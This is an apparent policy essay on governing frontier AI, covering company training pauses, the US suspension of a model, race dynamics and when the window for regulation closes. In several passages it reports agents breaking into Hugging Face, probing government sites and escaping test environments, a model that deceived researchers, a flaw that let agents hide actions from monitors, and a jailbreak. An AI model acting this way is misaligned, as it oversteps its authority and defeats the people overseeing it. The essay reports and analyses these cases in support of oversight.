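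Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that models used only inside the companies that build them are among the least regulated, because most rules take effect when a product is released. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and giving each hour less weight if the tester lacks full access or independence. An hour spent using the model as a customer would count for a fifth of an hour with full access to its inner workings, so 1,000 such hours would count as 200. The weights are placeholders, but they describe the problem well, since a company's own staff have access but lack independence, while most outsiders are independent but lack access.

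Outsiders depend largely on what AI companies choose to show them, though these companies have less control over the evidence than Kehoe had over research on lead. Outside investigators reported on the OpenAI incident within weeks, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### Is AI still a loosely defined technology?

In 2016 Parson classed AI among the loosely defined technologies, and the term is still loose, covering everything from translation programs to agents that break into computers. This looseness also explains a current difficulty with regulation. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have found that a model can also improve by using more computing power when it answers, so a model trained with less may be more capable than the threshold implies.

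Individual harms are easier to classify.

| Harm | Closest of Parson's types | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions by agents in tests | Risk from research itself | Behaviour documented, cause disputed | Potentially strong, as a few companies run the tests |
| Scams and sexual images | Harm depends on social response | Good on how they happen, poor on how often | Weak, because there are so many users |
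| Help for laboratory novices | Harm depends on social response | One trial, with older models | Fair while the developer runs the model, weak once anyone can download it |
| Severe loss of control | Risk from research itself, in an extreme form | Very weak | Potentially strong before release, uncertain afterwards |

Agents that misbehave during tests are therefore more like recombinant DNA in 1974 than like AI as Parson described it. The risk comes from work inside a few organisations that specialists understand and can interrupt. But frontier AI companies pay for their own tests, so no funder has the power over them that the NIH had over biologists.

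The type of risk can also change. An agent that misbehaves in a company's test is a research risk, but if a million customers used the same agent, the risk would depend on what each of them let it do. Genetic modification became harder to govern in the same way when it moved from laboratories to cotton fields.

### Which harms are known well enough

By Collingridge's test, people know enough about unauthorised actions by agents to justify control. According to the Digital Trends article, the UN panel wants tighter limits on the tools agents can use, logs of their activity, monitoring of their behaviour and a way to shut them down. These measures make sense whether poor security or flawed training caused the break-ins, so nobody has to settle that question before adopting them. The companies thought the evidence strong enough to pause some of their work.

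People also know enough to act against scams and sexual images made without consent. A rule can forbid these acts without defining the technology. Better statistics would help show whether enforcement works, but lawmakers don't need them to write the rule.

It is harder to decide whether to restrict the help AI gives laboratory novices. The trial does not show that AI makes an attack more likely, and it would be weak grounds for banning a model. But its upper estimate is a more than twofold increase in success at a typical task, which seems enough to justify precautions that developers can easily loosen, such as filters on dangerous biological questions. Developers could repeat the trial with each generation of models to decide whether to loosen or tighten the filters. Parson recommended this kind of adjustable control for poorly understood risks. He accepted that it would give technical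 bodies more authority and somewhat weaken democratic control.

Nobody knows enough about how a severe loss of control would happen to design a measure against a particular chain of events. The limits and logs that the UN panel recommends would reduce the risk somewhat, and the break-ins already justify them. To go further, regulators would have to decide how capable a model must be before stricter rules apply. Bengio and colleagues say researchers cannot yet set such thresholds with confidence. Even if they agreed on thresholds, they might not be able to tell when a model had crossed one, because its abilities may combine in ways that separate tests do not detect.

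## Frontier AI: how costly it has become to change course

The control horn predicts that once a technology is in wide use, acting on a harm may be too expensive even when people know enough about it. For frontier AI, the expense depends on whether a developer stops building new models or a company or government withdraws models that people already use. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, provided some evidence about the expense of each.

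### The four signs of inflexibility

Frontier AI is extremely capital-intensive. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of that pays for ordinary cloud computing and for Amazon's warehouses.

AI data centres are also large units. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW, which is close to the output of a big nuclear reactor. But a data centre contains many thousands of similar chips, so its owner can start using one part before finishing the rest.

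Data centres have shorter lead times than nuclear power plants. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to bring into operation, while new transmission lines take four to eight years in rich countries. Electricity supply is therefore often the slowest part of a data centre project.

AI also depends on specialised chips. Nvidia, the main designer, reported $89 billion of data-centre sales for the three months to late July 2026. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Relying on so few suppliers makes the industry fragile, but it also means governments have only a few companies to monitor, as they did with CFCs.

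In the earlier cases, the remaining life of the equipment explained the cost of late control better than its age did. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, whereas a coal station can run for forty. But AI spending is growing so fast that most of the equipment is always new, which makes AI harder to redirect than those short lifetimes suggest. If spending rose by 77 per cent every year, equipment less than two years old would make up over 70 per cent of everything bought in the previous five, and there would never be a year in which most of the industry's chips were wearing out.

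The same chips can run a different model, however, so a developer can replace a faulty model without replacing the data centre. The investment in chips and data centres makes it expensive to cut AI use sharply but hardly affects the cost of switching models.

The spending also resembles the start of Collingridge's hedging circle, in which planners fear a shortage much more than a surplus. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in 2024 that investing too little was dramatically riskier than investing too much. A company that builds on that principle must later find customers for its capacity.

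### How many people depend on it

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question. Large firms have gone further. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

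Most of these firms could probably still give AI up. Fewer than two in five companies in McKinsey's survey reported any effect on earnings, and that share had hardly changed in a year. But earnings are an imperfect measure of dependence, because a firm can reorganise its work around a tool that never raises its profits, especially if its competitors adopt the tool too.

Customers can also change suppliers easily, since the lead among models keeps passing from one company to another. On 7 September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model was ahead. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After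 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens, or fragments of words, in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*. Lower prices make it easier to switch suppliers, but they also encourage uses that nobody would have paid for at the old price.

Being able to switch suppliers is less useful if their models share a fault. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the trouble with their agents. Both companies rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to earn a reward. A customer who switched from one to the other in August would have found much the same problem.

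### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work several times in 2026. The table lists the main interruptions, including the one that a government caused.

| Company and dates | What stopped | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June to 1 July | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export order | Government lifted the order after Anthropic made security commitments |
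| OpenAI, two weeks after the July break-in; largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | New security requirements |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests on unreleased models | Unauthorised actions in tests | New checks; some work was still on hold on 31 August |
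| OpenAI, 11 days to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | Repairs and a ban on internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November to at least January 2027 | Start of training for its next frontier model | No incident | Not over by early December |

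After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed limited use again fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before restarting it, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued throughout.

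On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, because the model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. This may have been the first time a frontier developer held back one of its own models over its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay was short, and Astra came out in early September. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

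Anthropic's summer pauses followed four incidents, three that it disclosed on 30 July and one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes them as cases in which models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

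Reports differ on what caused OpenAI to pause training in September. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) placed the pause hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In October, the company instead said the trigger was a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training.

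OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it had already trained the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing an article in The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions reliably, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The replacement came out about seven weeks later, so OpenAI kept its place in the market despite dropping a finished model.

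Anthropic's November decision is the only one in the table that did not respond to an incident, an outside order or poor test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November. The delay does not affect models already on sale, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, although some coverage described it as a pause in releases. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory.

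### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much money they had cost. It did estimate that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. This is the search cost M in the formula for the cost of a mistake. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying, and it expects its staff to stop the work if they cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30. Monitoring reduces the other terms in the formula because an agent stopped this quickly would do far less damage than one that misbehaved unnoticed for days.

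A pause also leaves equipment underused. If a company owns $30 billion of chips that last five years, leaving them all idle for six weeks would waste about $700 million. The real loss would usually be much smaller, because the company could use the chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or test its safeguards. OpenAI did all three in August.

Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for its delay. Its newly listed shares rose 8 per cent to $99 around the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One day's price is weak evidence of why people bought the shares, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any slowdown would be ruinous.

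These episodes show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without serious harm, at least when it chooses the timing and its main rival has problems too, but not that it could stop for a year. Every halt that has ended was shorter than the suspension of leaded petrol sales that began in May 1925, after which the additive still spread for another half century.

### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

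The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is the closest thing to a test of withdrawing a frontier AI model. Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Three days later, on 12 June, the company received a US government order barring foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more capable hacking model on which it is built. The company then disabled both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

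The government's order therefore caused a general shutdown, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the order did not require one. Anthropic's position was that it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying.

The government's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. 9to5Mac relates that an official told Axios another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly raised the matter (Financial Express, *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?*). Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

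The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That number describes how widely the model was available, but few customers can have come to depend on it in three days. They could also return to Anthropic's other models, which stayed online, or use a competitor's. The episode shows that a government can remove a new model within hours, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a government removed one that firms had built their work around for two years.

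### Why nobody wants to stop alone

Competition has weakened the developers' promises. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to the Axios article on Astra. In June it argued that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports.

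A game with invented payoffs shows the reasoning. Two firms each choose to go slowly or to race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to firm A. The payoffs are the same for firm B with the roles reversed.

| | Firm B goes slowly | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A goes slowly | 3 | 0 |
| Firm A races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by going slowly. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both went slowly.

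Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that races. Racing is then worth 2 instead of 4 if the other firm goes slowly, and −1 instead of 1 if the other firm also races, so both firms do better by going slowly. Financial Express makes this reply to the argument that no firm can slow down first, saying that caution is no longer a competitive disadvantage if the same rules apply to every frontier developer.

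The reply depends on catching firms that cheat. If a regulator catches a fraction *q* of them, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds the gain of 1 only when *q* is more than half. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a group that works on AI standards, therefore asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" when he spoke to Nolan. Checking may be difficult, because a training run is easier to hide than CFC emissions, which measuring stations can detect in the air.

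The game also exaggerates the obstacle, since both companies paused without such a law. Their agents' break-ins had changed the payoffs, because a firm that raced on and caused another incident would have faced angry customers and lawmakers. Amodei also delayed training in November without an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argues that the industry must slow down. Competition seems to be a stronger barrier to long unilateral halts than to short ones.

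Rules made by one country do not end the rivalry between countries. Mint describes the objection that no pause could last, because the United States and China each fear falling behind the other. In September Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay ahead.

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on the size of its lead. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If two American firms are three months apart and the leader waits six weeks, it loses half its lead. If every American developer waits six weeks, their order stays the same, and the country loses between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. A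 national rule would therefore make a short delay much less damaging to each firm, while the country kept most of its lead. A year's delay would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, but that falls short of agreeing on limits.

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs once its competitors faced the same limits, and AI developers have begun to ask for something similar. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But DuPont could sell a replacement for the CFCs it gave up. An AI developer that slows down has no substitute to sell, so its support for common rules may weaken once they cost it money. The largest companies may also welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

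### Who decides when work can resume

Collingridge worried that experts committed to a technology would shield it from criticism. AI experts only partly fit this description. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Few engineers in the nuclear industry of the 1960s are likely to have made a similar request.

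The developers still control the important judgements. OpenAI itself decided that its September repairs were good enough, restarted training on 1 October and told the public on 23 October. On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in its systems earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

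The Fable 5 dispute shows that governments have the same weakness. Officials acted on a report from another company, and Anthropic said the officials had given it only verbal evidence. Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge who was right. A regulator with its own testers could have checked the technique before issuing the order, and perhaps settled the matter in a day. In November Amodei said Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access, which would help if they are free to publish their findings.

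### Halting new models and withdrawing old ones

When a developer halts training, its customers can keep using its existing models. The losses fall mainly on the company, its investors, and anyone who would have benefited from the next model. They grow the longer the halt lasts, and they also depend on what competitors do in the meantime. A rule that requires every developer to halt removes much of the loss.

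Withdrawing a model differs from delaying one because the burden falls on users, and it grows the longer they have relied on the product. Anthropic has announced on its website that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will give 50,000 employees access to Anthropic's model Claude and build products on it for banks, hospitals and public services. Anthropic could delay its next model without disrupting any of these users, but withdrawing the models they use would force thousands of people in other organisations to change how they work.

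Withdrawing a model would disrupt customers more if the rule applied to every developer. Fable 5's customers had other models to fall back on, but if regulators found a fault common to all frontier models and ordered every company to withdraw them, customers would have nothing similar left. They would have to return to older software or to people, which would depend on having kept staff who know how to do the work. Companies that expect AI to keep improving have little reason to pay for those staff.

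## Frontier AI: whether the early window is still open

Delaying a new model is easier than withdrawing an established one, so it is not obvious whether frontier AI is still in its early window, the period when a technology is easy to redirect. Most people who discuss the question treat it as a single window, and they disagree about whether it is wide open, closing or already shut.

### The case that it is closing

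In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to regulate frontier AI and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". Their example is the internet, whose designers wrote the early protocols for a small community that trusted its members. Researchers were already publishing on computer crime and weak security in the 1970s, but governments responded to single incidents and left the design alone. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The weaknesses remained when businesses moved online, and by then they were locked in.

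The comparison with the internet supports early action, but less strongly than it seems to, because a company can replace a model on its own servers overnight. Replacing the internet's protocols would have required everyone connected to it to cooperate. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers have more control over release than the internet's designers had.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that worried people. He compares studying those faults then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models were misbehaving in ways that researchers could study, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months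 a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

This is close to Croy's middle period between early and late. But the dates are Amodei's own judgement, and he runs one of the companies whose pace is in question.

Barnett (2026) makes the most detailed case in *The Closing Window*, which examines whether governments could still stop the training of more powerful models if they later decided to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. At present governments probably could, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most such chips are in a few large data centres that inspectors could monitor. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, and estimates of the reduction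 range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

How long the window lasts depends heavily on which rate in that range is right. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors cannot reliably find a group of 100. The requirement must fall 1,000-fold before developers can evade inspection, which takes a little over six years at the lower rate and less than two at the higher. Barnett thinks nobody may be able to recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends preparing now, while the burden is small. Using the powers later would be much more burdensome, since his plan includes restrictions on AI research.

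Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further immediately. They have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The case for waiting and learning

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is much more time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that even if laboratories improve models quickly, the effects on society depend on organisations adopting them. Adoption takes decades, because firms have to reorganise their work and are cautious where mistakes could kill people. If so, people will see most harms while they are still small.

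They want governments to fund research and reporting that reduce uncertainty, and to build resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few approved companies, because everyone would then depend on those companies. Much of this resembles Collingridge's view, since he also preferred being able to recover to being able to predict.

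The American government reached a similar view of timing for different reasons. Its 2025 AI Action Plan warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", a passage that Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) quote and dispute in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, was the plan's main staff drafter, according to an interview in Persuasion. Early rules can be mistaken. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions the 2001 American restrictions on stem-cell research, after which the country fell behind.

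Waiting for evidence works well when failures are visible. For American and Canadian air passengers, the chance of a fatal crash on each departure has fallen from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million now. Eguiluz and colleagues credit safety rules, although aircraft also improved for other reasons. Investigators can find a wreck within hours and work out what failed, but they had nothing comparable to find with leaded petrol.

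The events of 2026 raise a more specific problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. During one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting them. Slow adoption protects people from harms from wide use, such as lost jobs, but much less from harms from research.

### The case that competition has shut it

Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, comes close to saying that control is already lost. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a 2026 column in The Irish Times, he concludes that governments should certainly try to regulate AI but will probably fail. He cites the historian Niall Ferguson, who describes two simultaneous arms races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks the race between countries largely explains why Washington has not controlled the race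 between companies.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of such a race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides, the advantage to the winner, the harm from losing control, and how sure both sides are that a prize exists. In some conditions both sides pause, and in others both race. In a third case, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will carry on. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the other side sprints to catch up.

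Agreement is harder still because compliance is difficult to verify. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. AI training is also hard to detect, because a country cannot tell from outside whether a rival's data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Events in the autumn of 2026 gave Wolf more reason for pessimism. After leading American executives endorsed Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model but also released two new ones, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

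Still, competition has not prevented every kind of control. The American government cut off Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and companies paused their own training several times. So far, competition has prevented a long halt that binds everybody, but that may change, because in the Leuven model the side that is behind stops racing once it believes a catastrophe would be very damaging. Sharing evidence about incidents with a rival could therefore do more than restricting its chips. In a later column in The Irish Times, Wolf himself called for a global agreement on testing and said that the time to prepare is now.

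### A window for each decision

All three views assume that frontier AI is a single technology with a single window for steering it. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that a regulator has to choose not only when to act but also whether to act on the companies that build models or on the people who use them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about robots, points out that whoever makes the underlying model has control, while the effects appear in workplaces far away. A government could therefore be early in regulating model makers and late in regulating workplaces, or the reverse.

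Barnett's own analysis also supports this. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible (such as weak enforcement), six as difficult to reverse (such as society's dependence on AI), and five as almost impossible to reverse (such as the release of a dangerous model).

One way to test whether the windows differ is to apply Collingridge's idea of corrigibility and ask, for each decision, how soon a mistake would show and how hard it would be to reverse. The answers below are rough judgements.

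| Decision | How soon a mistake would show | What reversal would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Giving customers access to a hosted model | Days to months | Little at first, much more once customers have built on it |
| Publishing a model's weights | Late, or never | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Building a data centre | A few years | Much of the money, though the chips can do other work |
| Replacing staff with AI | Weeks for bad work, years for lost skills | Years of hiring and training |
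| Letting AI direct AI research | Perhaps only when a later model misbehaves | Going back to an older model, without unlearning the methods |
| Passing a law | Months to years | A new vote, if there is a majority for it |

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, add filters or switch the model off, even after millions of people have started using it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, anyone can copy and run the model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, Barnett reports, which a one-gigabit-per-second home connection can download in a little over two hours. Training may require tens of thousands of chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In the formula for the cost of a mistake, the correction time t₂ becomes infinite.

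Publishing a model's weights can still be reasonable. The error cost E may be close to zero for a weak model, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking what a model adds to the risks people already face from tools such as search engines. Publication also lets outside researchers examine the model. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it when a company or government switches off a service, which is how users of Fable 5 lost access. Open weights therefore make it easier for users to correct their own decisions, although the developer cannot correct its decision to publish.

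A developer can reduce the conflict by taking the reversible step first. It could offer a model as a hosted service for six months, watch what people do with it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. The developer would see misuse by ordinary customers, but not abuse that is only possible after somebody has removed the safeguards. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves before publication to discover that kind of abuse.

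Collingridge would have distrusted data centres as large as those used for frontier AI, and an owner who overestimates demand could lose billions. But their size helps governments, because inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. Governments would lose the chance to control AI through its hardware sooner if owners spread the same number of chips across thousands of small sites.

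A firm that uses AI instead of hiring junior lawyers will soon notice if the AI writes bad contracts, but it may take ten years to notice that it has no experienced lawyers. Firms may not see this as their own mistake, since each can hope to recruit lawyers trained elsewhere.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The worry is that a model used in AI research might pass a hidden fault on to its successor, and might also help design the tests meant to reveal it. A company that found the fault could return to an older model, but its researchers would still know the methods the faulty one had discovered, and rivals might already be using them.

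If a law is mistaken, firms may leave or complain, and legislators can repeal it. But an old law can stop working without anybody changing it. Ball told Persuasion that American agencies may legally analyse personal data they buy from companies, and that the expense of human analysts used to limit how much they analysed. AI removes most of that expense, so the law now allows far more surveillance than it did when legislators wrote it.

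The early window closes at different times for different parts of frontier AI. A government that did nothing for two years could probably still regulate hosted models, but it could not recall weights published in the meantime. This supports both early action on irreversible steps and waiting on reversible ones.

### Policies that make correction easier

Several existing policies apply parts of Collingridge's advice. In a capability-triggered commitment, a company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises in advance to add safeguards or stop if a model passes the threshold. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 on this basis in May 2025. The company doesn't have to predict when a danger will arrive, but somebody still has to think of the danger. A similar list of dangers for refrigerants in 1930 would have included fire and poisoning but not damage to the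 ozone layer.

A company can also withdraw a self-imposed promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. Amodei now wants a law that would block a model above certain thresholds unless its safeguards had improved to match. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he proposes no figures for them.

He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one, except in safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that AI help halves the time between models with each generation, so that the gaps shrink from six months to three, then to about six weeks, three weeks and eleven days. All five models would arrive within a year. If each model had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, no gap could be shorter than about three months, and the five would take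 at least 18 months. Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, would lengthen only the last gap.

Incident reporting shortens t₁, the time it takes to discover a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harms after release, and think existing regulators could handle many of the problems it revealed. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Reporting helps only with harms that somebody notices and connects with AI.

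Outside audits address the Kehoe problem, in which the producer controls the evidence. Amodei concedes that his own company's long safety reports have this weakness, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He proposes giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic has begun to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept another for its real policy, which suggests that a company can easily meet a reporting rule without revealing much.

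*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that oversight amounts to control only if information arrives in time for someone to change the outcome. It asks for evidence that an overseer has stopped something, which an organisation chart cannot show.

Review dates make legislators reconsider a rule. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for the strictest duties on AI models without a new law, much like adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. Some laws go further and expire unless legislators renew them. An expiry date protects people from an outdated rule, but it also lets opponents end the rule just by preventing a vote.

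### How Europe loosened its rules

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties for users and makers of AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, and most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products like machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

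The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were late. Postponing the Act's central duties took about eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the Act. Eguiluz and colleagues had praised the Act in 2025 as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, partly because it was adaptable.

Loosening a rule can be a proper correction. The United States relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA because experts had learned that the standard laboratory bacteria were harmless. Europe postponed its rules on AI in recruitment and schools because firms and authorities were not ready, without new evidence that these uses were safe. Delaying rules until standards are ready may still be sensible, since firms cannot easily comply with requirements that nobody has spelled out. The law that postponed these rules also added bans on AI-made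 intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

The postponement may have effects that a later vote cannot undo. Under the original Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began would be exempt unless their makers significantly changed the design. If that exemption follows the new dates, firms have 16 more months to install systems that will be largely exempt. A rule that is easy to change can therefore help a technology become entrenched.

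The Montreal Protocol's procedure, with its six months' notice and regular scientific reports, offered more protection against this. Legislators could copy part of it by requiring a published assessment of the likely harm before anyone postpones a safety rule.

### Signs that a window has closed

People who say that a window has closed, or that it is still open, should be able to say what would change their minds.

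| Window | Evidence that it had closed |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing a hosted model | Officials confirm a serious fault but leave the model running because hospitals or banks cannot work without it |
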